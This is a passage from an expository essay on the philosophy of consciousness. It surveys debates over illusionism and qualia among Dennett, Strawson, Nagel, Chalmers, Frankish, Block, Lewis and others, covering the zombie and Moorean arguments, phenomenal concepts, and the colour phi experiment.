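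Searle thought Dennett had reached his view from two assumptions, that science uses objective methods and that nothing exists unless such methods can verify it. He replied that "objective" has two meanings. It is an objective fact that many people have back pain, in that it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and doctors can study it. The pains themselves are subjective, in that they exist only because somebody feels them. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the methods of science that there are no feelings. It is less effective against Dennett's story of Chase, the coffee taster, which was meant to show that qualia elude the person who has them as well as the scientists.

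### Strawson and Dennett's reply

In *The Consciousness Deniers* (New York Review of Books, March 2018), Galen Strawson called the denial of conscious experience the silliest claim anyone has ever made, and he named Dennett, Rorty and Feyerabend among those who had made it. He knew that most of them would say they believed in consciousness, but he thought they had redefined the word to exclude qualia.

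A functionalist will object that reducing consciousness to something else does not deny that it exists. Strawson answered with an imaginary Pizza Theory, which says that consciousness is really just pizza. Its supporters can insist that they believe in consciousness, since pizza exists. But he argued that they are in effect denying it, because we know what experience is like and we know that it isn't pizza. He thought the same of anyone who says that experience is nothing more than behaviour and dispositions to behave. He admitted that this answer formally begs the question, but thought that doing so is sometimes the correct response.

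Strawson believes that experience is entirely physical. In his view, physicists describe the structure of matter in numbers and equations, but not what the stuff with that structure is like in itself, so nobody knows enough about matter to say that experience couldn't be physical. He thinks people who deny experience assume, as Descartes did, that we do know enough, and conclude that, since everything is physical, there is no experience. This diagnosis fits only part of Dennett's case, because his stories about coffee and beer don't depend on any premise about matter.

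The New York Review of Books also published Dennett's reply, with a rejoinder by Strawson. Dennett wrote that of course consciousness exists, but that it isn't what most people think it is. He found it strange to claim, as Strawson had, that we know something fundamental about the nature of experience just by having it. He compared this to the way some people with cancer think they know something fundamental about their cancer because it is theirs. They know how it seems to them, he argued, but nobody would set that against medical research. He also rejected Strawson's description of the illusion. On Dennett's account, it seems to many people who reflect on consciousness that they are directly acquainted with special properties, but they are wrong.

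The comparison with cancer is only partly fair. A tumour can grow for years before the patient feels anything, so its nature has little to do with how it seems to them. Strawson is talking only about how a pain feels, so he thinks research may discover much about the causes of that feeling but nothing more about the feeling itself.

Strawson also wrote that if Dennett is right, nobody has ever really suffered, even from torture or famine. Dennett called this a misrepresentation and compared it to the fear that society would collapse if people gave up the idea of an immortal soul. Balog's *The Abolition of Phenomena* (2023) similarly argues that illusionism undermines the moral concerns of the people who hold it. Even if this were true, it would not show that illusionism is false, but it does raise a fair question for Dennett about why pain matters. He thought pains matter because of everything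 they do to a person, while Strawson and Balog think they matter because of how they feel.

### Nagel and the chocolate bar

Thomas Nagel, whose 1974 essay about bats made "what it is like" the standard phrase for conscious experience, reviewed Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* in The New York Review of Books in March 2017. He praised much of the book, including its account of how evolution produces abilities in creatures that do not understand them, but he objected to Dennett's treatment of the first-person point of view. When Nagel looks at an American flag, it seems to him that there are red stripes in his visual field. As Nagel understood Dennett's account, he believes in those stripes as a child believes in Santa Claus, and neither is real.

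Nagel thought that Dennett was asking people to ignore something glaringly obvious to protect materialism. He argued that physics has advanced since the seventeenth century by leaving the mind out of its subject matter, so it is unsurprising that it can't account for the mind now. That history explains how physics could be incomplete without showing that it is. Roy Black, a bioengineer who agreed with Nagel that experience is real, wrote in a letter to the magazine that life once seemed as mysterious as consciousness, and biochemists explained it without anything non-physical. He asked why the missing factor in consciousness shouldn't be some new kind of physical one.

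Nagel answered that he did not doubt that neural activity causes experience, but was asking what experience is. He argued that physical concepts, including those for dark energy and the growth of an egg, describe the world from no particular point of view, while an experience exists for somebody. He suggested that neurons, and perhaps still simpler things, have nonphysical properties that can combine to make up a subject of experience.

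In *What Daniel Dennett gets wrong*, a review of Dennett's memoir, Nagel (2023) objected that when he bites into a chocolate bar, he has a taste sensation of a particular quality, and it seems undeniable to him that he is aware of it. Dennett accepted that Nagel believes this, but he thought of beliefs as patterns in what people do and say, so on his view Nagel's belief is little more than a readiness to talk and act in certain ways. To Nagel, that leaves out the taste. He ended the review by saying that he thought Dennett was wrong but did not know what was right.

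### Can it seem so without being so?

Searle, Strawson and Nagel all rely on the principle that if it seems to someone that she is having an experience, she is having one. Strawson's example is a person under hypnosis who seems to feel intense pain. He argues that her pain is not illusory, even though her body is undamaged, because to seem to feel pain is to be in pain. The principle seems correct in that case, and it would refute Dennett immediately.

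Frankish replies that "seems" has two meanings. If seeming to see green means having an experience with the same feel as seeing green, then there is no gap between seeming and reality. But illusionists mean that a person's brain represents her as having an experience with that feel, and a representation can be false, just as a map can show an island that isn't there. Frankish accepts a weaker form of the principle that there is no gap. True and false representations of this kind are the same from the person's own point of view, which is why she can't discover the error by looking inward.

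Dennett put this more starkly in 2007, in a passage that Strawson quotes against him: "There are no real seemings". He meant that there is no inner event of seeming in addition to the person's judgement. On his view, judgements are about qualia in the way that novels are about their characters. John Updike's character Rabbit Angstrom seems like a real person, but he doesn't exist.

Chalmers thinks illusionism is false, but he agrees with Dennett and Frankish that it isn't self-contradictory. His example in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018) is the common impression that we see the whole scene before us in sharp detail. He thinks this is probably an illusion, and that it can consist simply in a false judgement about how much detail our experience contains, without a second, fully detailed experience. Illusionists extend that explanation to every experience.

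The critics have to explain why seeming to be in pain is more than judging that one is in pain. They usually answer that people know their experiences in a special way, which philosophers call acquaintance. *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* (Shabasson 2024) quotes two statements of this view. Philip Goff says that a pain is a feeling, and "when you feel it, you know how it feels". Chalmers wrote in 1997 that having an experience automatically puts a person in an intimate relation of knowledge to it. On this view, nothing comes between the person and the pain, so there is no step at which a mistake could occur.

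Frankish objects that such knowledge would be useless to the person who had it. To remember a pain, describe it or worry about it, she needs a representation of it in her brain, and a representation can be wrong. So her certainty would not extend to anything she thought or said about the pain. Acquaintance also leaves out how her reactions affect the way an experience seems to her, which Dennett had illustrated with coffee and beer. Frankish adds that it's hard to see how a physical organism could be acquainted with anything in this way, so someone who appeals to acquaintance may have to give up materialism about the person as well as about the pain.

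The first objection seems the strongest. If Searle's written claim that he is conscious comes from processes that could have gone wrong, the claim can't be infallible, even if something else about him is. But a defender of acquaintance can accept this and say that the sentence only expresses knowledge Searle already had. Neither side has been able to prove to the other that such knowledge does or doesn't exist.

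### The Moorean argument

In 1939 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore tried to prove that there is an external world by holding up his two hands. If there are hands, he reasoned, there are things outside the mind, and he was surer of the hands than of any sceptic's argument. Chalmers uses the same strategy against illusionism:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
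3. So illusionism is false.

The second premise is supposed to follow from the meaning of the words, because feeling pain means having a conscious experience, and illusionists deny that conscious experiences exist. The conclusion follows from the premises, so an illusionist has to reject at least one of them.

Frankish's distinctions show how he would answer. He uses "experience" for the states that the senses produce, whatever those states turn out to be. If feeling pain means being in such a state, with all its effects, then people do feel pain and illusionists agree, so the second premise is false. If it means being in a state with a phenomenal property, a felt quality beyond these, then the first premise is false. Dennett's answer was much the same. Chalmers says Dennett's 1978 paper on computers denied that people feel pain, but in it Dennett rejected that conclusion and gave up only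 the ordinary definition of pain.

Chalmers thinks this answer is an evasion. He says that when we find it obvious that people feel pain, we mean pain in the phenomenal sense. An illusionist who grants that people feel pain in this sense must then, he says, explain why brain processes come with a feeling, which is the hard problem again. If he were an illusionist, he would say flatly that nobody has ever felt pain. He would say that brains register damage, evaluate it as bad and try to make it stop, and that introspection mistakenly presents this as a feeling.

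Chalmers is right that illusionists have to deny something almost everyone finds obvious, but it's less clear that the obvious thing is exactly what he says it is. A woman with a toothache is sure that she is in pain and that it is awful, but she may have no opinion about whether the awfulness is anything more than the pain's effects on her.

Chalmers imagines the illusionist replying that the first premise begs the question, and that illusionism predicts that people will find it unbelievable. The realist agrees about the prediction but says that the evidence is that people feel pain, not that they find pain obvious. Chalmers remarks that the illusionist has the more interesting lines and that it is easy to sympathise with the illusionist against the realist's "foot-stamping", but he still sides with the realist.

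François Kammerer, an illusionist, argues in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that the first premise cannot have the support it needs. According to the summary in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers*, he thinks Moore's strategy works against purely philosophical arguments but fails against scientific ones. Nobody can refute the theory of relativity by insisting that two distant events obviously happened at the same time. Since the case for illusionism is partly scientific, the realist needs a stronger kind of certainty than Moore had about his hands, which Kammerer calls "super-Moorean". The illusionist will then offer to explain away the feeling of having this certainty, and can repeat the move if the realist claims special certainty about that too. After a few rounds, Kammerer argues, the realist's claims are no longer common sense and depend on a disputed theory such as acquaintance. If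 that theory already implies that illusionism is false, the realist's argument begs the question.

*Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* doubts that illusionism deserves comparison with relativity. Later observations confirmed the predictions of Einstein's theory, and astronomers and physicists built their work on it. Illusionism has no such record, so people might reasonably resist it on the basis of common sense. But the paper denies that phenomenal consciousness is part of common sense, and concludes that the Moorean argument can't refute illusionism. This seems a better criticism of that argument than the comparison with relativity. Common sense may guarantee that people feel pain, as it guarantees that Moore has hands. If it doesn't also settle what feeling pain consists in, the realist needs a further argument to show that pain involves a phenomenal property.

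### The zombie argument

Chalmers's best-known argument starts from the same certainty that experience exists, and it is aimed at all materialists, including those who believe in qualia. *Describing zombies*, a short reply by another philosopher, gives its four steps as they appear in Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind* (1996):

1. There are conscious experiences in our world.
2. A world physically identical to ours, but without those experiences, is logically possible.
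3. So the facts about consciousness are further facts, over and above the physical ones.
4. So materialism is false.

The second step is Chalmers's claim that the description of a zombie contains no contradiction. By contrast, a description of a world with every atom in the same place as in ours but no tables would contradict itself, because atoms arranged that way are tables. If consciousness were made of physical facts as tables are, zombies should be impossible in the same way. The third step follows if we assume that whatever we can coherently describe in this way is possible.

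Searle thought Dennett's position was absurd, and he found several of Chalmers's claims absurd too. Chalmers and Searle argued about those claims in *Consciousness and the Philosophers* (1997), where Chalmers remarked that one person's obvious truth about consciousness is another's absurdity.

Dennett rejected the second step. He held that two creatures that behave exactly alike must also be psychologically alike, so a zombie is impossible. In "The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies" (1995), he argued that people who think they have conceived of one have not imagined it in enough detail. A zombie has to do everything a person does, including wincing at the dentist's, remembering the last visit, dreading the next, noticing that dread, and wondering whether other people's toothaches are like its own. Dennett compared the zombie to a body that lacks health although every organ works perfectly.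 Anyone who thinks they can imagine such a body must be picturing health as a separate, removable part.

Dennett made his view easier to attack by writing in *Consciousness Explained* that zombies are actual and "We're all zombies". He warned in a footnote that it would be desperately dishonest to quote this out of context. Strawson quoted it along with Dennett's own definition, by which there is nothing it is like to be a zombie, and concluded that Dennett thought there was nothing it is like to be a person. But Dennett's next sentence limited the claim to a mysterious sort of consciousness that makes no difference to anything. He meant that a zombie that monitored its own states as closely as people do would be as sure of its inner life as they are, and that nobody has the extra thing the zombie supposedly lacks.

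Frankish agrees that when people picture zombies as having no inner life, they are picturing creatures with weaker powers of introspection than ours, even though zombies are by definition physically identical to us. He concedes that illusionists still have to show how introspective powers would be enough for an inner life.

The comparison with health is persuasive because physiologists can explain how working organs make a body healthy. Nobody can yet do this for pain, so it is still easy to describe all the mechanisms involved and wonder whether the pain is there. Dennett blamed this on a failure of imagination. He may be right, but he did not identify a contradiction in the description of the zombie. Other materialists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that this shows they are possible.

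### Why people say there is a hard problem

A zombie duplicate of Chalmers would write the same books as Chalmers, including the claim that it has experiences no physical theory can explain, and its typing would have the same physical causes as his. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that on Chalmers's own theory, the physical Chalmers argues for consciousness for no valid reason and turns out to be right by a separate miracle. Chalmers quotes this in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* and takes the difficulty seriously.

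The "meta-problem of consciousness" is Chalmers's name for the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. People say that they can't see how consciousness could be physical, that explaining behaviour doesn't explain experience, that nobody can know what it is like to be a bat, or that someone else might see red where they see green. Saying these things is behaviour, which Chalmers expects scientists to be able to explain by finding the mechanisms that produce it. The meta-problem is therefore an "easy" problem in his sense, though he doesn't expect it to be simple. Dualists and illusionists can work on it together, since solving it doesn't require assuming that experience exists or that it doesn't.

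An illusionist could then use the solution against belief in experience, much as Frankish did with his comparison to UFOs. Chalmers sets out this debunking argument as follows:

1. Something independent of consciousness correctly explains why we have the beliefs about it that we do.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

People have used arguments of this form against belief in God and in objective moral truths. One of Chalmers's three replies is that explaining why people say and judge that they have experiences is not the same as explaining their beliefs. He thinks that when someone believes she is having a certain experience, the experience is part of the belief, so a full explanation of the belief must include it. Another reply is that beliefs about experience are justified by acquaintance and do not need the right causal history.

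His third reply is about the word "independent". A physicist could explain why people believe in tables by describing particles and light, without mentioning tables. This doesn't discredit the belief, because the particles make up tables, and the tables cause the belief. An explanation can depend on something it doesn't mention. To debunk experience, the illusionist has to show that experience neither causes our judgements about it nor makes up anything that causes them.

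The first two replies will not convince anyone who doubts that there is acquaintance. The third is better, but it helps a dualist less than a materialist, because the comparison with tables fails if experience is separate from the physical processes that explain our judgements. Chalmers sees this and gives a second argument that he finds more troubling. If the explanation of our intuitions about consciousness is independent of consciousness, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those intuitions to be correct, so perhaps they are not.

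Chalmers thinks a believer in experience should hold that it plays the causal role in the processes that lead people to talk about it. Physicists and neuroscientists would be describing the structure of those processes, and consciousness would be what has the structure. He thinks this is the best way to avoid making it an accident that people say they are conscious. But he admits that the structure seems to explain the talk whatever has it, which makes the presence of consciousness look like luck. He concludes that neither illusionists nor their opponents have a satisfactory answer to the charge of absurdity, and that finding one will take major new ideas. He also says that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist.

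### The illusion problem

Illusionists face their own version of the meta-problem, which Frankish calls the illusion problem. They must explain why experiences seem to have felt qualities if they have none, and why the impression is so strong. Their explanation can't appeal to an inner experience of the illusion, since that experience would itself have felt qualities.

Illusionists must also explain how people could have an idea of felt redness if nothing has ever been phenomenally red. Frankish suggests that the idea might have two parts. One is a general notion of a simple, private quality that a person knows immediately. The other is an ability to recognise a particular kind of brain state when it recurs, without knowing that it is a brain state. Together they produce the thought "that quality again". He compares this to a believer at a séance who points to something and says "that kind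 of ectoplasm". The believer may recognise the same stuff every time, although ectoplasm does not exist.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, whose work Frankish draws on, uses the Penrose triangle to explain how something ordinary could look impossible. The triangle is a drawing of a solid figure whose three corners cannot fit together in space, but Richard Gregory built an ungainly wooden object that looks like one from exactly one angle. Humphrey thinks sensations are brain states that look unremarkable from outside but magical to whoever has them. He also thinks evolution favoured the illusion because creatures that find their own experience marvellous take more interest in staying alive.

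Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, argues that a full solution to the meta-problem would leave nothing else to explain. If scientists explained all our intuitions about felt qualities, anyone who still believed in those qualities would have to justify the belief, and he expects the justification to involve either dualism or some mysterious inner subjectivity. Chalmers thinks an account of people's judgements and reactions would miss the phenomenon, and he asks illusionists to explain how a mind without phenomenal consciousness could be like this. Frankish can reply that "like this" describes only how the mind represents itself, but he agrees that nobody has yet explained in detail how it does so.

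Kammerer also asks why illusionism is so much harder to accept than other claims about illusions, a question he calls the illusion meta-problem. People shown two equal lines that look unequal will believe a ruler. Frankish mentions an idea from the philosopher Derk Pereboom that may help. We can check our eyes by moving closer or using instruments, but we have no second point of view from which to check introspection. This would explain why nobody notices the error in introspection, but not why so many people find the suggestion of an error absurd. They can't check some of their oldest memories either, yet they readily admit that they may be wrong about them.

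## Materialists who keep qualia

Most materialists think that a person in pain really feels something, and that the feeling is physical. They disagree with Dennett, who denied qualia, and with Chalmers, who thinks felt experience is something beyond the physical facts. Frankish calls them conservative realists because they accept felt experience and expect existing science to explain it. They disagree widely about how it fits into a physical world, and some are much closer to Dennett than others.

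### Block's two kinds of consciousness

Ned Block thinks people use the word "consciousness" for several different things. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), he separated phenomenal consciousness, or experience itself, from access consciousness. A state has access consciousness if the person or animal in it can freely use its content to reason and to control behavior. People can usually report such states, but Block left reporting out of the definition so that it would cover animals. A dog that sees its lead and runs to the door has access consciousness.

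People with blindsight, usually after damage to the visual cortex, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter presses them to guess whether an X or an O is there, they are often right. Block did not count this as access consciousness, because a patient can't reason from the information until he has heard himself guess. He also assumed that the patient has no experience of the letter, since that is what the patient says. Dennett objected that Block was using a test of access to detect experience, and concluded that experience without access makes no sense. That inference seems too quick, because a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature but is not itself temperature. Still, Block had no independent way to check whether the patient experienced the letter.

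In *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, Block used the distinction against the claim in *Consciousness Explained* that human consciousness is largely a product of culture, which children take in during early training. If Dennett meant experience, Block thought the claim was obviously false, because children learn their culture by seeing and hearing. He thought nobody should take seriously the idea that Helen Keller first tasted her food at seven, when she began to learn language. He granted that culture affects what experience is like, but compared this to its effect on feet. People who have always gone barefoot have different feet from people who wear narrow high heels, but culture did not create feet. Block thought the claim was also false of access consciousness, because dogs have it. He accepted it for some elaborate ways of thinking about oneself, but only because any elaborate idea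 takes some culture to acquire.

Block thought Dennett's theory came closest to being a theory of access. If Block is right, it explains how information becomes available to a person but not what it is like to have it. In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, Block (2001) contrasted functionalists such as Dennett, who identify consciousness with a role in the brain, with physicalists, who in his use of the word identify it with the biological process that fills the role. The difference is like that between the presidency and the person who holds the office.

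Dennett replied that Block had begged the question by assuming a distinction that Dennett had argued against. He thought the difference was one of degree. Someone with normal sight can take in at a glance a bright orange italic X, about two inches high, on a blue-green background, with a grey smudge on one arm. The blindsight patient gets only the information "X, not O". On this view, what Block calls experience is access to a great deal of information at once. Seventeen years later, Dennett (2012) still called the distinction indefensible.

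Block seems right about culture, and Dennett's reply does not help, because seeing rich colours isn't a cultural achievement either. Block cites Eleanor Rosch's finding that the Dani of New Guinea, who have only two colour words, remember colours in many respects as English speakers do. But Dennett could have dropped the claim about culture and kept his theory of access. Dennett's appeal to richness is less secure, because it does not fit the astronauts' flashes that Seager described. Block also argues from experiments, such as George Sperling's with briefly flashed letters, that people experience more than they can access.

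### Two concepts of one brain state

Block's distinction does not explain how a feeling could be physical. Many materialists developed their answer in response to a story by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a brilliant scientist, has lived since birth in a black-and-white room, where she learns every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees a red rose, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she already knew all the physical facts, this must be a non-physical fact.

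Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. He thought people who expect her to be surprised have not really imagined her knowing everything physical. Papineau writes in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* that philosophers now widely regard this sort of answer as unsatisfactory, and that most materialists concede that Mary lacks something in her room and that zombies are conceivable. These materialists say she lacks a concept. When she sees the rose, she gains a new way of thinking about a brain state she has studied for years. Philosophers call this way of thinking a phenomenal concept, and on most accounts a person acquires it by having the experience.

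The discovery that water is H₂O seems to offer only a partial model for identifying pain with something physical. People pick out water as the clear liquid that fills rivers, and they can easily imagine a clear liquid that is not H₂O. But the feel of pain is not just a sign that helps people recognise it, because anything that felt exactly like pain would be pain. If people picked out pain by its feel and scientists did so by its chemistry, pain would seem to have two properties, and a dualist would ask whether the feel was physical.

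Brian Loar answered in 1990 that a phenomenal concept is an ability to recognise a state when it recurs, as in the thought "that again". It refers directly to a physical property of the brain, not by way of a further property. The scientific concept refers directly to the same property, though nobody could get from one concept to the other by reasoning alone. Polcyn, in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, objects that it remains a mystery why the two concepts refer to the same thing. A materialist can reply that an identity needs evidence but not an explanation. For example, once astronomers knew that the morning star was the evening star, there was nothing further to explain about why it was.

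Papineau has tried to explain how these concepts work. He once proposed that a person forms a mental phrase, "the experience: —", and fills the gap with the experience itself or an imagined copy. He gave this up because Mary could look away from the rose and correctly think "I am not having that experience now", a thought that could never be true on his proposal. His later account starts with someone who sees a bird in the garden, wonders afterwards whether it was a migrant, and recognises it another day. Papineau suggests that the brain stores a sensory template of the bird and uses it to collect information, such as that the bird eats seeds. He thinks people can use the same kind of template to think about the experience of seeing the bird.

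He also uses his account to explain why dualism is tempting. When someone thinks about seeing red by imagining it, her thought includes something like the experience. When she thinks about activity in her visual cortex, her thought includes nothing like it, so she concludes that the scientific description has left the experience out. But a description can refer to an experience without producing it, as the word "pain" does.

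In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers writes that this strategy attempts the next best thing to explaining consciousness physically, which is to explain physically why people find a gap between brain and experience. He objects by asking whether zombies would have phenomenal concepts. If not, these concepts are as hard to explain physically as consciousness was. If so, the concepts cannot explain what people know and zombies don't. Materialists have replied in various ways, but an illusionist can accept that zombies would have the concepts and use this to support the debunking argument.

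James Tartaglia presses a similar point in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*. On the two-concepts view, the concept of felt redness does not conflict with materialism because it refers to something without telling us anything about it. Tartaglia thinks there is no stable position between illusionism and giving up materialism. His argument is strong against anyone who says both that the concept is a bare label and that it shows us what redness is like. Loar's supporters can answer that what redness is like is simply the brain state, and that people know it by being in it. Frankish points out that the early identity theorists U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart, by contrast, denied that phenomenal properties exist, and that Place called them "mythological". In *Illusionism’s discontent*, Katalin Balog, a materialist who keeps these properties, suggests calling Frankish's position "conservative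 eliminativism", since he shares her view that the world is purely physical.

### Lewis's "yes and no"

Lewis (1999), in *Should a materialist believe in qualia?*, a paper he first published in 1995, answered "Yes and no". He treated "qualia" as a name for whatever fills a certain role in folk psychology. According to folk psychology, an experience has typical causes and effects, there is something it is like to have it, and a person who has it can recognise and imagine it. Lewis thought folk psychology also includes what he called the Identification Thesis, that having an experience tells a person exactly what that experience is. Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, uses an imaginary man called Fred to show why a materialist cannot accept this thesis. Applied to pain, the argument consists of four claims that cannot all be true:

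1. If Fred is in pain, he knows, or could work out, exactly what pain is.
2. Fred is in pain.
3. Part of what pain is, is being a certain brain state.
4. Fred does not know, and could not work out, that pain is that brain state.

The second and fourth claims are hard to deny, and the third is Lewis's materialism, so he gave up the first and accepted that nothing in a physical world perfectly fits the folk idea of qualia. He thought some brain states come close, and he was willing to call them qualia. But he held that nobody has settled how close is close enough, and that the choice of a standard is partly political. An opponent who wants materialism to look bizarre may call the materialist's qualia fakes, while a conservative materialist like Lewis may say, with equal right, that qualia exist but are not quite what people take them to be.

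Lewis thought his materialism accounted for how experiences feel. He had argued in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* that a theory of what makes a state pain must also be a theory of how that state feels. On his account, what Mary gains when she sees the rose is the ability to recognise, remember and imagine the experience of red.

Lewis had asked the philosopher Robert Adams to see how little Lewis's position eliminated. Adams (1995) replied in *Qualia*, in the same journal issue, that it was "much too much". He had gone to see Warner Sallman's painting *Head of Christ*, which he knew from many reproductions and did not much like, because he was curious to know what it looked like. No doubt he came away better able to imagine and recognise the painting, but that was not why he went. He wanted the knowledge he had in the act of seeing it, and he thought such knowledge was a large part of what makes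 life worth living.

Adams is convincing about why people go to see paintings. But Lewis could reply that Adams wanted the experience, which he can have even if materialism is true. Adams would have to show that the experience also gave him knowledge of a quality that no physical description could capture. For this he relies on introspection, which he trusts at least as much as his sight of the words on a page.

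### Diet qualia

Lewis's view requires that something still deserves the name "qualia" once the most troublesome part of the idea is removed. The materialists whom Frankish calls weak illusionists go further. They drop all four of the properties that Dennett attacked and use "qualia" to mean only the subjective feel of an experience, whatever that turns out to be. Dennett began with a similar notion, describing qualia as "the ways things seem to us" before he listed the properties that philosophers attach to them.

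Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, argued that this modest notion has no content of its own. Borrowing from soft drinks, he distinguished three kinds of qualia:

- Classic qualia are intrinsic, ineffable and subjective.
- Diet qualia are what is supposed to remain when one removes those features, namely the bare feel.
- Zero qualia are whatever properties of an experience lead a person to judge that it has classic qualia.

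A materialist can easily accept zero qualia, since they need not involve any feel. Frankish objects to weak illusionism because nobody can say what diet qualia add to zero qualia. One answer is that diet qualia seem to be intrinsic, ineffable and private, though they are not. But if "seem" means only that people are disposed to judge that diet qualia have these properties, then diet qualia are zero qualia, and if it means something more, the answer relies on the classic notion of qualia.

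Frankish's opponents may think he is asking for a definition that nobody can give. People can't define red for someone blind from birth either, and they don't conclude that "red" is meaningless. But his challenge is harder for fellow materialists to dismiss. Anyone who says that a feel is a physical property ought to be able to say what makes that property a feel. If they answer that it is the property that makes people talk about feels, they are giving Frankish's own answer.

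Suppose a drug makes a man insist that he is seeing vivid red, although the brain state that usually causes such reports is absent. A materialist who believes in qualia can say that the man is wrong about his experience, which suggests that the feel is separate from the judgement. Frankish can also say that the man lacks the relevant property, because he defines it as whatever *typically* triggers the judgement. Both then say that the same brain state is missing, but they disagree about whether it is a feel.

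In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, a 2016 commentary on Frankish, Schwitzgebel tries to define experience by example, without any theory, as one might explain "furniture" by listing tables, chairs and lamps and excluding doors and sinks. His positive examples include the taste of a drink, the tune of "Happy Birthday" sung in one's head, sudden fear on the road, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the release of growth hormone, and the knowledge that six times four is twenty-four when one is not thinking about it. He defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious thing that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack. He does not claim that it is private, ineffable, intrinsic or non-physical, and his best guess is that it is none of these in general.

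Schwitzgebel added a condition to keep the definition from becoming trivial. The definition must leave people able to wonder, at least for a moment, how experience is related to what the brain does. He thought Frankish's substitute failed this test. If consciousness were only a disposition to judge that one has special experiences, a snail with no such disposition would not be conscious, and there would be nothing to wonder about. He thinks people can sensibly wonder whether snails are conscious.

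The condition establishes less than Schwitzgebel needs. Before chemistry, people could wonder whether water was an element, but this shows only that their concept left the question open, since water was H₂O all along. Frankish replied that Schwitzgebel had found a neutral description of what theories of consciousness must explain, which illusionists could also adopt, but had not given realists the substantial notion they wanted. *A dialogue with Ordinary Person Keith* (Downes 2023) summarises a later exchange, in which Frankish held that people have no real answer when asked what their experiences have in common, since seeing blue is just seeing blue and pain is just pain. Schwitzgebel again answered that the examples are enough.

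The definition works if the examples share a real feature, and both sides think they do. They disagree about whether what people find obvious is that feature or a mistaken picture of it. Shabasson goes further than Frankish, arguing that four realist accounts of phenomenal consciousness are all conceptually incoherent, and therefore that realism is too. That follows only if there are no other realist accounts, and a bare definition by example may be one.

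### Is the dispute about words?

Materialists agree on so much else that it is fair to ask what their dispute over qualia is about. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, Mandik (2016) suspects that many problems about consciousness depend on a small set of technical terms, such as "qualia", "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness", that philosophers define in terms of one another. If so, denying that qualia exist may be no clearer than asserting that they do.

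One way to compare the sides without relying on their terminology is to ask what each would say about a woman tasting coffee. They all expect her to recognise it, notice that it is more bitter than yesterday's, reach for the sugar, and say that she couldn't describe the taste to someone who had never had coffee. Illusionists also agree that she is consciously tasting it. *Are Feels Real?*, an essay critical of Frankish, quotes him as saying that people "certainly have conscious experiences", including episodes of tasting. In comments quoted in *Phenomenal Consciousness*, he adds that when people talk about what an experience is like, they refer to something real, its psychological impact, but misclassify it as a felt quality. The sides disagree about other descriptions of her experience.

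| Claim about the woman | Dennett | Two-concepts materialists | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| She behaves and talks as coffee drinkers do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She is consciously tasting the coffee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Events in her brain lead her to say that the taste is special | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her experience has a felt quality | No, though she may judge that it has | Yes, a physical one | Yes |
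| She could taste it even if the taste had no further effect on her | No | They need not agree | Possibly |
| A machine with states in all the same roles would taste it too | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

The dispute between Dennett and Lewis looks largely verbal. Lewis was also a functionalist about the mind, and he agreed that nothing has all the features people ascribe to qualia. He thought the choice between saying "there are no qualia" and "qualia are not quite what we thought" was partly political. Dennett had written in 1988 that the difference between eliminative and reductive materialism is often tactical.

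Dennett's disagreement with Loar and Papineau is only partly verbal. Loar and Papineau hold that when the woman thinks "this taste", she is thinking about a state of her brain, while an illusionist holds that she misrepresents that state as having a quality it lacks. Psychologists might discover how much her concept attributes to its object. But even if they found that the concept includes a false description, they could still disagree about whether it refers to the brain state. Stich raised the same difficulty about beliefs.

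Block and Dennett would still disagree if they both gave up the word "qualia". Suppose the woman is deep in an argument when she sips her coffee, and the sip leaves her with no memory of the taste, no reaction to it and no inclination to mention it. Block thinks she may still have tasted the coffee, and Dennett has to deny it. They would also disagree about whether the patient under an anaesthetic suffered when the stab of pain left no trace.

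## Experiments that both sides cite

Block and Dennett disagree about whether a person can taste a sip of coffee that has no further effect on her. Psychologists have run many experiments on events that people barely register, such as a flash lasting a fraction of a second, and on large changes that people fail to notice. Dennett and his critics mostly accept the results but disagree about what the participants were conscious of.

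### Colour phi

If two small lights flash one after the other, fairly close together, people see a single light moving from the first place to the second. Psychologists call this the phi phenomenon. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what people would see if the lights had different colours, and Kolers and Michael von Grünau published the answer in 1976. *The Logic of Appearance* describes a version in which a red spot appears for about 150 milliseconds and, after a gap of about 50 milliseconds, a green spot appears a little way off. People reported one spot that moved towards the second position and abruptly turned green about halfway there.

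The spot seems to turn green before it reaches the position of the second light, yet the brain cannot register green until that light has flashed. The brain must therefore work out the movement and the change of colour after the second flash. Dennett and Kinsbourne asked whether it does so before or after the person becomes conscious of the spots.

Dennett and Kinsbourne explained the two possibilities with a witness who sees a long-haired woman jog past and later says, wrongly, that she wore glasses, because he has confused her with another woman he once saw. On the account they called Orwellian, he consciously saw her without glasses and his memory changed a moment later, much as officials in Orwell's *1984* rewrite old newspapers. On the Stalinesque account, his brain added the glasses before he was conscious of her. He experienced a woman in glasses and remembers that experience correctly,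 just as someone might accurately remember one of Stalin's show trials, which really took place but relied on false evidence.

On the Orwellian account of colour phi, the person is briefly conscious of a still red spot and then of a still green one, and her brain replaces the memory almost at once. On the Stalinesque account, her brain delays the red spot until it has processed the green one, and adds the movement before she is conscious of either. Broadcasters similarly delay live programmes by a few seconds so they can cut out swearing.

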